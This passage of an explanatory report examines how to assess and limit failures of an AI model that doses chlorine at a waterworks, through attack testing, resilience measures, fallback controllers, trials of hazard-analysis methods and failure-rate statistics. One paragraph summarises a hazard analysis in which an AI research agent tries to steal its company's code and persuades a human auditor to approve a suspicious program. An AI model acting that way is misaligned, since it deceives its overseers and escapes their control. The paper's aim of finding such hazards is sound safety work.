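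Thapa and colleagues therefore want tests to measure the time from the start of an attack to its containment, as well as whether a detector notices it. Suppose the waterworks' alarm sounds after five minutes, but staff need two hours to get permission to switch the model off. A laboratory test would record a fast detection, while customers could receive badly treated water for two hours.

### Untried attacks, live plants and old results

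The usual objection to testing is that it covers only the attacks somebody tried. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) gives an example from ordinary network traffic. Four detectors were nearly perfect on known attacks and mostly coped with altered versions of them. But they missed 24% to 77% of the traffic from attack families absent from their training data, so an operator who saw only the first two results would have been far too confident.

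Computers now let testers try far more attacks than they could design by hand. Researchers had designed 36 attacks by hand on the SWaT testbed, whereas *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports 117,960 generated automatically from the plant's data. But even 100,000 variations on familiar attacks may still omit the one that matters. A better check on new threats is to keep whole families of attack out of the training data and use them only for the test, as in the network study. Even then, although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

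Attacking a live plant is also rarely acceptable. Testing the fixed logic that way could send a dangerous dose towards 200,000 people. Blakely's method avoids this problem by altering recorded data, but the controllers in the recording can't respond to a false reading as they would in a live plant. Simulators can include that response, but his results give reason to distrust their detection rates. The detectors' ranking carried over somewhat better, although about 22% of pairs swapped places. A copy of the waterworks is therefore more useful for finding flaws and comparing safeguards than for predicting how many attacks the real plant would stop.

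Test results also go out of date with each quarterly update, so the practical answer is to automate the known attacks and run them against every new version before it reaches the plant. As with STPA, the vendor could do most of this once for all forty customers. Skilled testers would still need to look for new attacks from time to time, and should keep some of their tests secret so that the vendor can't tune the model to pass them.

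This routine is affordable, but it leaves the works exposed from the time an attacker finds a new weakness until the vendor fixes it. Microsoft tells its designers to assume that attackers will get past some safeguards, however well the team has tested them.

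## The case for assuming failure and limiting its consequences

Supporters of resilience extend that assumption from attacks to accidents. They expect the dosing model to fail one day in a way that nobody listed, calculated or tried, however good the analysis. They therefore identify the service the public cannot do without and design the plant so that no fault in the AI can take it away. At the waterworks, that service is safe water for 200,000 people. The works probably bought the model to save chlorine, and could give up that saving for a month without harming anyone.

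Igor Linkov and Alexander Kott, of the US Army's research laboratories, are prominent advocates of this view for computer systems. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has turned it into an engineering method for utilities. British financial regulators require banks and other firms to show that their most important services could survive a severe disruption.

### Why prevention is not enough

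Linkov and Kott (2018) argue in *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* that risk assessment breaks down in highly connected systems. An assessor has to estimate how likely each threat is and how far the damage would spread, but there are too many connections to trace. An operator that does not know what threat to expect also cannot tell which parts are critical, so it has to strengthen all of them, and each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. Linkov and Kott recommend that the operator stop strengthening parts sooner, accept the remaining risk and spend the money saved on recovery.

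The cost argument relies on conceptual diagrams rather than figures from operators. It is stronger for a national power grid than for a single waterworks, where an engineer can trace most of the connections in a few weeks. Even at a waterworks, though, nobody can list everything a retrained model might do.

Linkov and Kott distinguish resilience from robustness. When the same fault hits two plants, the one that loses less service is more robust, and if they lose the same amount, the one that recovers faster is more resilient. Drinking water systems need both, because a quick recovery doesn't protect customers who have already drunk unsafe water.

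### The resilience curve

Kott and Linkov (2021), in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, propose plotting how well a system performs its function, F(t), from before an incident until after the recovery. The area under the curve, compared with the area if nothing had gone wrong, gives a first measure of resilience:

R = (area under F(t)) / (F(0) × T)

Here F(0) is the normal level of service and T is the length of the period. Suppose two waterworks each have an incident during a 100-hour period:

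| | Fall in supply | Hours of normal supply lost | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works A | To 40% for 10 hours | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.94 |
| Works B | To zero for 4 hours | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.96 |

Works B has the better score, but a hospital with no water tank would be much better off with works A. The result also depends on what the engineers plot. If they plot litres delivered, a week of under-chlorinated water will not show up, so they need to plot litres of safe water.

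*How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) raises the further problem that the area depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the system. A plant that has faced only weak attacks will have an excellent score. The measure therefore works best for comparing two designs under the same attack.

Ellis, Parker and colleagues, including Kott, tried this on a simulated military vehicle in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023). They connected a driving simulator to electronic control units from a Toyota security testbed, then simulated malware that kept the engine's cooling fan on. The fan used about 50 horsepower, which cut the torque available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. A defensive program monitored the coolant temperature, waited to confirm that the anomaly persisted, and then reinstalled the fan controller's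 software.

The researchers attacked at 283 seconds in one run and at 619 seconds in another. Over the period when the attacked vehicle differed from the normal one, the area under its fuel-efficiency curve fell by 10.76% in the first run and 11.42% in the second. In a simple model they fitted to the results, the vehicle's performance in the first run fell by about 0.8% of its remaining value each second for 101 seconds. Once recovery began, the vehicle made up nearly 5% of the shortfall each second.

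With those values, about three-quarters of the loss came before recovery started. Halving the wait would have cut the total loss by more than 60%, while doubling the speed of recovery would have cut it by only about 13%. If a waterworks behaved similarly, it would gain more from deciding quickly to switch the model off than from restoring it quickly. *Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats* (2025) similarly separates the time to detect an attack on a communication network from the time to return to stable operation.

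Two attacks on one simulated fan controller provide little evidence, and the defenders had prepared for that exact fault. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes more systematic experiments with a truck that has automatic defences on board. Neither project studied AI that controls infrastructure.

### The resilience matrix and NIST's four goals

A curve shows how much service a plant lost but not what to improve. For that, Linkov and other researchers developed a resilience matrix, and Collier, Panwar and colleagues (2015) include a matrix-based approach in *Security Metrics in Industrial Control Systems*. The columns are the stages of an incident and the rows are four domains: physical, information, cognitive and social. The waterworks might fill it in like this:

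| | Plan | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Store treated water | The stored water supplies the town | Flush badly treated water out of the tank | Add storage if the town nearly ran out |
| Information | Keep a clean copy of the last good model | The alarm works without the model | Restore the clean copy | Add the incident to the tests for new versions |
| Cognitive | Practise dosing by hand | Staff realise that the model is wrong | Staff decide when to trust it again | The manager revises the rule for switching it off |
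| Social | Agree on public warnings with the health authority | The authority warns customers | Neighbouring works lend staff | The vendor warns its other customers |

A team of engineers would probably fill the first two rows without help and leave gaps in the other two. But the matrix does not show how good the entries are. "Practise dosing by hand", for example, could mean a monthly exercise or a slide in a training course.

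NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), volume 2 of Special Publication 800-160, sets four goals that nearly match the columns: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. NIST wants systems to withstand faults and failures as well as attacks, and to keep performing essential functions when degraded. This scope is broader than that of NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI.

### Consequence-driven engineering

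Idaho National Laboratory's method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), starts from a pessimistic premise. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), a skilled and determined attacker who targets an infrastructure network will get in. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the process and can afford the necessary equipment. The work has four phases:

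1. **Prioritise consequences.** The team lists events that would cripple the organisation, drops those that nobody could cause by cyber means, and scores the rest by severity.
2. **Analyse the systems.** For each of the worst events, it maps the equipment, suppliers and procedures involved, and looks for anything that staff trust without checking.
3. **Think like the attacker.** It works out how someone could cause the event, including what information they would need and where they could most easily get it.
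4. **Protect and mitigate.** It tries to make the event impossible by cyber means. If it can't, it looks for ways to detect the attack, respond to it and recover.

To calculate the severity score, the team rates each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria and multiplies each rating by a weight. In an example for the power industry, the area affected, the duration and the number of systems affected each have a weight of 3. Confidence in the restored system has a weight of 2, as does safety, and cost has a weight of 1, so the maximum is 70 points. Freeman and colleagues applied this to a real accident in which a new power plant lost its control system, the oil pumps did not start and a steam turbine was badly damaged. Repairs and lost income came to $42 million. The accident scored 3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 38 points, or 54% of the maximum.

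The waterworks manager could rank events this way without knowing any failure rates, which would help with the long, unranked lists that STPA produces. But the ranking omits likelihood, so a nearly impossible event can come first. Freeman and colleagues partly reintroduce likelihood in the last phase, when the team may consider how difficult each attack is and whether anyone has used the technique before.

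The most useful idea in CCE is its distinction between protections, which make a harmful event impossible to cause by cyber means, and mitigations, which only make it harder to cause or less damaging. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a tank that a computer-controlled pump could overfill. A separate float switch cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. An attacker who controls the computer still cannot overfill the tank, because the switch takes no commands from the computer.

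CCE is a method for countering sabotage, but the float switch would also stop an overflow caused by a programming error. The team does not have to predict the error as long as it predicts the overflow.

### Impact tolerances

Financial regulators express the same idea as a limit on disruption. In the UK, a firm must identify its important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest or most extensive tolerable disruption. It must then show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. For the waterworks, one tolerance might be that no home goes without water for more than 12 hours. This would distinguish a short total outage from a long partial one, unlike the area under a curve.

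An AI system can fail without an outage. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a lending model that gradually becomes less accurate as a bank's customers change. The model still scores every application on time, so it would not breach a tolerance based only on downtime. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined 150 incidents involving AI systems with several components and found that crashes took an average of 12 minutes to detect, while silent failures took 4.2 days. Most of these systems used language models, and none of the evidence came specifically from infrastructure.

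In July 2026, Shelby proposed five steps for bringing AI into the existing rules. The first is to list every AI component that an important service depends on, including those inside purchased products. The second is to rate how critical each component is and how easily the firm could do without it. Shelby calls a component "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback, and "degradable" if the service could continue at a lower standard without AI. The dosing model would be critical but degradable, if the works can dose without it.

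The third step is to set a tolerance for wrong outputs as well as for downtime. The works might decide that the model has failed if its proposed doses differ from laboratory results by more than 15% in two consecutive samples, even if every dose arrived on time. The fourth step is to maintain a working fallback and practise using it. The fifth is to add up the firm's dependence on each AI provider across its services, because a provider that seems unimportant to each service may be vital to all of them together.

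The fourth step is the most demanding. Shelby does not count a fallback as a safeguard if it exists in a document but has no staff or budget. For example, a bank that scraps its old fraud rules after buying a model may still list them as the fallback, although nobody could now run them. Shelby's examples are hypothetical and come from finance. No operator seems to have tested the five steps on a physical plant, though they would probably transfer fairly easily.

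### Limits, fallbacks and updates

The simplest way to limit the consequences of a failure is to set a hard limit outside the model, like the fixed logic at the waterworks. Because this logic is software, an intruder who reaches it could widen the range of doses it allows. The works could also install a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose at normal flow, a limit that no software can override. The same pump might still deliver too much at night, when less water passes through the works.

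A limit can block a bad dose, but the waterworks still needs a good one to use instead. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, solves this with three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a monitor that switches control between them. At the waterworks, the complex controller is the dosing model. The simple one could add a fixed amount of chlorine per litre, set cautiously for the season. It would use more chlorine than the model, but an engineer could check it in an afternoon.

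The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe. Suppose water takes 60 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the outlet, and the analyser measures it after 10. If the monitor waits for two low readings five minutes apart, it will switch 15 minutes after the first low dose. The simple controller then doses new water correctly, but 15 minutes' worth of under-dosed water will start to reach the outlet 45 minutes after the switch. So the works also needs a second dosing point near the outlet, or a valve that can hold back the under-dosed water.

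Manual operation is the fallback when the simple controller is also out of action. It needs separate pump controls, a printed dosing table and someone on every shift who can use both. Even then, manual dosing would probably be less precise and might force the works to treat less water. That would be an example of the gradual loss of performance that NIST's concept note calls for.

Isolation prevents a fault in one part from disabling the others. The dosing model should only be able to send a number to the fixed logic, so that a compromised model cannot change the limits or silence the alarm. If the model freezes, a timer outside it should start the simple controller. Paul and Nandy tested isolation by injecting faults into a language-model system with six components. When each component had its own memory, connections and usage limits, the share of simultaneous requests affected fell from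 78% to 28%. They used only one test system, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a plant.

Staged updates limit how many works a fault can reach. The vendor could install a new version at two of its forty customers, wait a fortnight and then continue. Each works should keep the old version so that it can roll back. The fortnight's trial should catch an obvious fault, but not a subtle one. At two unsafe doses a year per works, the vendor would expect only about 0.15 unsafe doses across the two sites in a fortnight. Even if the update doubled that rate, there would be a 73% chance of no unsafe doses during the trial. An update released in June would also be running at all forty works months before the water turned cold.

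### The dosing system redesigned

A team that assumed failure would keep the model but stop relying on it for safety. It would add the simple controller, connect the chlorine analyser directly to a valve at the outlet, and store enough treated water to supply the town for 12 hours. If the chlorine is too low or too high, the valve closes and the town draws on the stored water while staff fix the problem.

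The protections differ in how much they depend on the cause of a bad dose. The table assumes that the dose is too low:

| Protection | Fouled ammonia probe | Faulty update | Intruder chooses a harmful dose within the range | Same intruder also replays old analyser readings over the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range of doses | Only if the dose leaves the range | Only if the dose leaves the range | No | No |
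| Return to the previous version | No | Yes, once staff notice | No | No |
| Monitor and simple controller | Yes, if the cautious dose is high enough | Yes | Yes, if the intruder cannot alter them | No, because nothing triggers the switch |
| Analyser wired directly to the valve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The valve works in all four cases because it responds to the chlorine level in the water, not to the model's output. It would also work if the factory upstream discharged far more ammonia than anyone planned for, as long as the analyser still gave a correct reading. Since ammonia might affect that reading, the works should add a second instrument that measures chlorine in a different way. Engineers still have to study how the instruments and the valve could fail, but that is much easier than predicting everything a learned model might do.

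Closing the valve is also dangerous, because a town without water cannot fight fires or run its hospital normally. Closing it replaces a possible poisoning or outbreak with a possible outage, which staff have 12 hours to prevent before the stored water runs out. If a drill shows that they need 20 hours to restart the works safely, the works must store more water or find a faster way to restart.

### Costs, lost benefits and forgotten skills

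Valves and storage tanks cost money, and each works needs its own, whereas forty works could share one analysis of the model. However, a risk analysis or attack test needs revisiting every time the vendor retrains the model, which would be 40 times in ten years, while a valve does not. Some works will already have suitable storage and valves, and for them the main expense may be wiring and practice.

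Critics can also say that so much caution wastes the AI. If the simple controller is in charge for 5% of the year, the works may lose more than 5% of the model's benefit, because a sensible monitor will hand over control mostly in unusual conditions, such as a flood, when a good model may most outperform a fixed formula. For drinking water that loss seems acceptable, since the works would keep the everyday savings. It would be harder to accept on a power grid that could not balance supply and demand without its model, where the operator would have what Shelby calls an irreducible dependency.

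Staff who rarely dose by hand will get worse at it, as CISA warns. The remedy is to practise on the real plant, with the model switched off and an experienced colleague present. One day of practice a month would cost the works about 3% of the model's annual savings. Shelby also points to the danger that managers who see the AI working well will cut the staff the fallback depends on.

Extra safeguards can also do harm. Kott and Linkov warn that each new mechanism gives attackers something else to attack and may interfere with existing ones. An intruder who made the analyser read low could cut off the town's supply, and a faulty analyser could do so by accident. The works could require two out of three instruments to agree before the valve closes, but then it would have three instruments to maintain. Kott and Linkov propose measuring resilience with and without each safeguard instead of assuming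 that more is better.

Resilience is difficult to measure before a crisis. Kott and Linkov themselves describe the measurement of cyber resilience as "in its infancy". MITRE (2018) collected nearly 500 possible metrics, which suggests there is no agreement on which to use. Researchers also struggle to get access to working plants, so *Beyond Resilience* (2026) had to rely on a public database of cyber incidents and on recordings from an industrial testbed.

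An operator has an advantage here because it can run drills on its own plant. The manager of the waterworks could have someone switch the model off without warning on a winter night, and time how long the shift takes to notice, start the simple controller and confirm with a laboratory sample that the water is safe. The drill would show whether that shift could restore safe dosing before the stored water ran out, but it would not give a general score for resilience or cover every kind of failure.

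## Do structured methods find more hazards and threats?

Even a team that assumes failure has to think of the events it wants to prevent, such as a tank overflowing or chlorine running low. The other approaches depend even more on a list of what could go wrong. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA produces a better list than older methods do, and advocates of threat modelling make similar claims for their own methods. Researchers have tested such claims in a few small experiments, mostly with students, and none of these involved AI that runs infrastructure.

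Many of these studies measure precision, the share of a team's findings that are correct, and recall, the share of existing hazards that the team found. If a waterworks has 40 hazards and a team reports 25, of which 20 are real, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Recall usually matters more for safety because a missed hazard can make people ill, while a false finding wastes an engineer's time.

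### Trials of safety methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The groups had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. Each analysis ended with the group writing a joint list of software safety requirements.

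| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Students took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA but produced about 36% more requirements, so STPA still yielded slightly more requirements per minute. The students used nearly all of their two hours with STPA, so they might have found more with extra time.

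Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", but they had no complete list of requirements to compare against. They divided each method's requirements by the total that all three methods produced. The three averages add up to 100%, which is possible only if no two methods produced the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates twice. Either way, a requirement that all three methods missed would not affect the score. The differences were statistically significant, but they came from only three joint lists per method. The researchers' group also included a developer of STPA software.

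They also describe an earlier case study in which Leveson and colleagues used STPA to analyse an aircraft wheel brake and identified hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. This supports STPA, though Leveson was testing her own method.

EPRI, the power companies' research institute, made a broader comparison of six methods, using examples from nuclear plants: two forms of FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and purpose graph analysis, a newer technique with some military uses. Utility engineers had told EPRI that the traditional methods were less effective for digital equipment than they wanted. Ray Torok of EPRI presented the work to the NRC's advisers (transcript in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013).

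For digital upgrades, the nuclear industry mostly used design FMEA, which starts from the parts. EPRI rated this method poorly for finding hazards that involve no failure and for showing how equipment fits into the plant. The method also produced very long documents. Torok guessed that a 1,000-page analysis might shrink to 100 pages if engineers first chose the plant-level events that mattered and looked only for their causes.

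The advisers disagreed about how useful these FMEAs were. Dennis Bley said he had reviewed many FMEAs for highly redundant systems without finding anything especially useful. Myron Hecht, a consultant to the committee, replied that an FMEA with no surprises reassures the people who depend on the system. Both points seem fair. Such an FMEA can show that a plant copes with failed parts, but it is little help in identifying harm that can occur when every part is working.

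EPRI concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital systems, and later sponsored HAZCADS, which combines STPA with fault trees. EPRI's ratings were based on expert judgement, and Torok admitted that his own team did not always agree on them. Teikari also compared fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, using worked examples rather than a trial. These studies give the waterworks a modest reason to use STPA for the dosing model and its software and keep FMEA for the pumps and valves.

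### Trials of threat modelling

More experiments have tested threat modelling, and several research teams have repeated earlier ones. Mbaka and Tuma repeated a 110-student experiment comparing two variants of STRIDE. Their 45 students worked mostly in pairs on the design of a home monitoring system. Average precision was 40% with one variant and 43% with the other, compared with 62% and 58% in the original experiment, where teams were larger and had about twice as much time.

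The teams differed far more than the variants did. One team's precision was 87%, while two of the 22 teams reported no correct threats. Another reported seven correct threats and 63 wrong ones. Some of the "wrong" threats may have been real, because the researchers also rejected threats that students had not explained. Even so, a manager should probably worry more about who will do the analysis than about which variant they will use.

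The original experiment found a significant difference in recall between the variants. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, so their replication could not confirm the result that matters most for safety.

In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws*, Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) measured recall for a checklist of 19 types of flaw. Six master's and doctoral students applied it to the same home monitoring system, whose design had 48 known flaws. On average, 93% of the flaws they reported were real, but they found only half of the known flaws. The researchers say that STRIDE studies gave similar figures and suggest that high precision with low recall may be typical of manual analysis. However, the STRIDE precision figures of 40% to 62% do not fit that pattern. The low recall is more worrying, because a team may not know that it has missed flaws.

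Adding reviewers would help, but perhaps less than expected. If two people each find half the flaws and their misses are independent, together they will find three-quarters. But four of the six students missed flaws of the same two types and noted that the design documents lacked the necessary information. At the waterworks, if no document mentions the new factory upstream, ten reviewers could all fail to notice that the fixed logic's upper limit is out of date, so visiting the river might be more useful than adding another reviewer.

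The results of comparisons between methods have also changed when researchers repeated them. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, describe an experiment in which people identified threats more effectively with a visual method than with a textual one. In the replication, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and safeguards people identified. An operator therefore has reason to be wary of choosing a method based on one experiment.

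Results from students may also not apply to professionals. Tuma and Mbaka note that experts tend to cover the categories of threat more evenly, while novices report many cases of tampering, denial of service and information disclosure. A method that reminds people of neglected categories could therefore help a student more than an experienced tester.

The few trials with professionals are small. In one that Mbaka and Tuma (2024) cite in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, researchers compared two kinds of fault tree, first with seven doctoral candidates and then with 11 practitioners, and found no major difference in the quality of the results. Mbaka and Tuma also cite two experiments on attack trees, one with students and one with practitioners. Attack trees break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it. Participants found more threats with them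 than with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse a system, but the difference was not statistically significant in at least one of the experiments.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) is the most informative study of professionals. Seven automotive experts analysed a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, listing threats first and ranking them afterwards. A team of four used a risk-first version, identifying the most important assets and then looking for threats to them. Each team had up to six hours.

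| | Ordinary STRIDE | Risk-first version |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Judged correct | 12 | 13 |
| Too little detail to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 |

The ordinary team's list was twice as long, but the other team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the ordinary team found. The ordinary team found more correct threats of medium or low priority (eight, compared with five) and finished about an hour early.

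Only one team used each method, so the results may differ because of the people rather than the methods. The risk-first team had an extra member, a trainee, and relied more on its expert in the vehicle's design. The lead researcher judged the threats after watching the teams work, so the judging was not blind, though industry experts checked it.

### AI products and language models

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Each method produced 22 findings for how training data is prepared. For how the model works with its filters, FMEA produced 14 findings and STPA produced 16.

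The totals were similar, but the two methods differed in the kinds of problems they revealed. With both methods, the researchers noticed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including words that particular social groups use. Only STPA led them to consider that the team responsible for ethical standards might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The dosing model could have the same problem if the waterworks told the vendor about the new factory only after the vendor had trained the next version.

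The researchers also managed without detailed information about the model, which is encouraging for operators whose vendors keep their models secret. They describe the work as a proof of concept. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over into the other. A smaller interview study that Rismani and colleagues cite in their earlier paper concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

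*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. It starts from a published sketch of a safety case and adds causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. In one scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve a suspicious program. In another, managers delay a shutdown because they want the work finished. These hazards are plausible, but the sketch was never meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it is a fairly easy test for STPA. The paper does not claim that only STPA could find them. It recommends that a company run a pilot to compare the results and costs of STPA with those of its current methods.

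The evidence on AI systems therefore consists mostly of case studies by people who favour the methods. The Google pilot, which the paper cites in support, has the same weakness, because John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, also co-wrote the report on that pilot. He was also part of EPRI's team at the 2013 meeting. The results may still be right, but an independent trial would be more convincing than another case study by the same people.

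Language models could greatly reduce the effort of structured analysis. The frontier AI paper argues that STPA suits them because it divides the work into small steps that people can check afterwards. Mbaka and Tuma designed a trial of a narrower task, deciding whether the threats on an existing list are real. Half the threats are false ones the researchers planted. Participants receive a diagram of the system, advice from a language model, both, or neither.

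The researchers tried the design on 41 master's students in preparation for a trial with professionals. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than today's, so its results would be weak evidence about current models. The planted threats are still useful because they show how often people accept threats that sound plausible but are wrong. A language model could write 200 threats for the waterworks in a few minutes, but at ten minutes each, the engineers would need about 33 hours to check them.

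### Why a longer list may not be a better one

Nobody has a complete list of the hazards at a real plant, so nobody can calculate a team's recall there. An operator can make a rough estimate by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the hazards, there are 20 / 0.4 = 50 in total. The teams found 38 between them, so about 12 remain.

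This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. It is still useful as a warning, because if the two lists hardly overlap, the teams have probably missed many hazards.

Counts also depend on how finely a team divides its findings. One engineer might write "the model proposes too little chlorine", while another lists that error separately for cold water, cloudy water and high ammonia. The second list is three times as long and perhaps more helpful, but the extra entries may not be new hazards.

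Findings vary even more in importance. A team could list 40 ways for the dosing pump to stop and still miss the case where the fixed logic blocks a high dose that the water needs. Torok made a similar point about software. A program can cause harm without containing any faults if its requirements are wrong, and it can be safe despite its faults if the rest of the plant can handle them. A method that uncovered 50 harmless bugs would score higher on a simple count than one that uncovered the single wrong requirement.

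### A decisive trial

These experiments compared structured methods with each other or measured one alone. None included a group that discussed the design without a formal method, so they cannot show whether structure helps.

Researchers could write realistic design documents for the waterworks and plant 30 hazards in them, including broken parts, wrong requirements, gaps in the winter training data and a night shift that cannot dose by hand. Outside experts would rate the severity of each hazard beforehand. The researchers would randomly assign teams of professionals to use STPA, FMEA or free discussion, and give every team the same amount of time. Judges would see all findings in the same format, without knowing which method produced them, and give more credit for severe hazards.

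Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the share of hazards found has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across teams, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 12 points, roughly the gap between STPA and FMEA in Stuttgart. A common rule of thumb gives 16 × (15/12)² = 25 teams per group. Three groups with four people per team would require 300 professionals, which helps explain why researchers use students.

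Planted hazards test only for problems that the researchers thought of. Researchers could also store each team's list of hazards and compare it with what later goes wrong. Twenty of the vendor's forty customers, chosen at random, could use STPA on their own plants while the other twenty used FMEA. At two unsafe doses a year each, the forty customers would have about 80 cases a year to compare with the lists, although many might share a cause.

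The researchers would also need to compare total unsafe doses in the two groups. If a team finds a hazard and the works fixes it, no incident will follow, so checking incidents alone would miss the method's successes.

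## Can the likelihood of an AI failure be estimated?

Once a team has identified the important hazards, it has to decide which to address first, and most ranking schemes use the likelihood of each hazard. NIST tells users of its AI framework to document likelihood, and GAO has criticised federal assessments of AI in infrastructure for leaving it out.

Leveson and Thomas regard estimates of the likelihood of software failure as false precision, because software does not wear out at random as a bearing does. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes engineers who go further and consider the demand for probabilities of design faults "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Littlewood and Strigini, who specialise in software reliability, disagree with them. They point out that engineers who prefer another way of certifying software still have to argue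 that their method leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability.

A program with a permanent flaw can also have a failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1991), explains that software is either right or wrong for a given input, but the inputs that expose a flaw arrive at unpredictable times. For the dosing model, that timing depends on the river. How well anyone can estimate the rate depends on whether the evidence comes from tests, incident records or experts.

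### The rule of three

If the dosing model runs for two years and the works finds no unsafe doses, the true rate of unsafe doses could still be above zero, because the works may have been lucky.

If failures happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

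Two years is 17,520 hours, so the bound is about 1.7 in 10,000 per hour, or 1.5 unsafe doses a year. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains, this means that if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no unsafe doses in two years would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being lower.

| Claim about the failure rate | Failure-free running needed |
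|---|---|
| Below 12 a year | 3 months |
| Below 1.5 a year | 2 years |
| Below 1 in 100,000 per hour (about once in 11 years) | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| Below once in 500 years | 1,500 years |
| Below 1 in a billion per hour | About 342,000 years |

The last row is the level that regulators expect of critical aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that testing could not show that a system meets it. They calculated that if a program has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no other information should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

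A waterworks does not need the reliability required of aircraft, and Littlewood and Strigini later rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. The vendor's forty customers could together collect 300,000 hours in about ten months, but the vendor replaces the model every three months. Three months of data from a single works can only show that its failure rate is below 12 a year, while data from all forty can show that the rate is below about 0.3 a year at each works.

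### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the model and its operating conditions stay the same, that failures are independent, and that someone notices every failure. If the works detects only half its unsafe doses, the two-year upper bound doubles from 1.5 to 3 a year.

Operating conditions matter more. If 2% of running time is in cold, cloudy water, two years include only about 350 such hours, and the upper bound on the failure rate in those conditions is roughly one per 117 hours. Even that bound is too optimistic, because the hours are grouped into spells. If there were ten cold spells, and the model either copes with a whole spell or fails, the works has run only ten tests, and ten successes cannot rule out a failure rate of one spell in four.

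Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may be correlated, more failure-free running can eventually reduce confidence in the software's reliability. A very long clean record can also mean that the tests kept repeating the same easy conditions, such as mild winters, which provide little evidence about how the software would perform in a harsh one.

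Poor records cause a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a car should intervene. If the failure log doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, an assessor can reach an over-optimistic conclusion even with a cautious method. The waterworks should therefore record whether each unsafe dose was too low or too high.

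Testing a new version of the system on old readings is much faster than waiting for new ones from the river. But replaying the same winter repeatedly would add no new evidence, and the score is only as reliable as the vendor's record of the correct doses.

Fixing the model after each failure also brings diminishing returns. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined in 1993, total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and each repair can introduce a new fault.

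### Starting from what engineers already know

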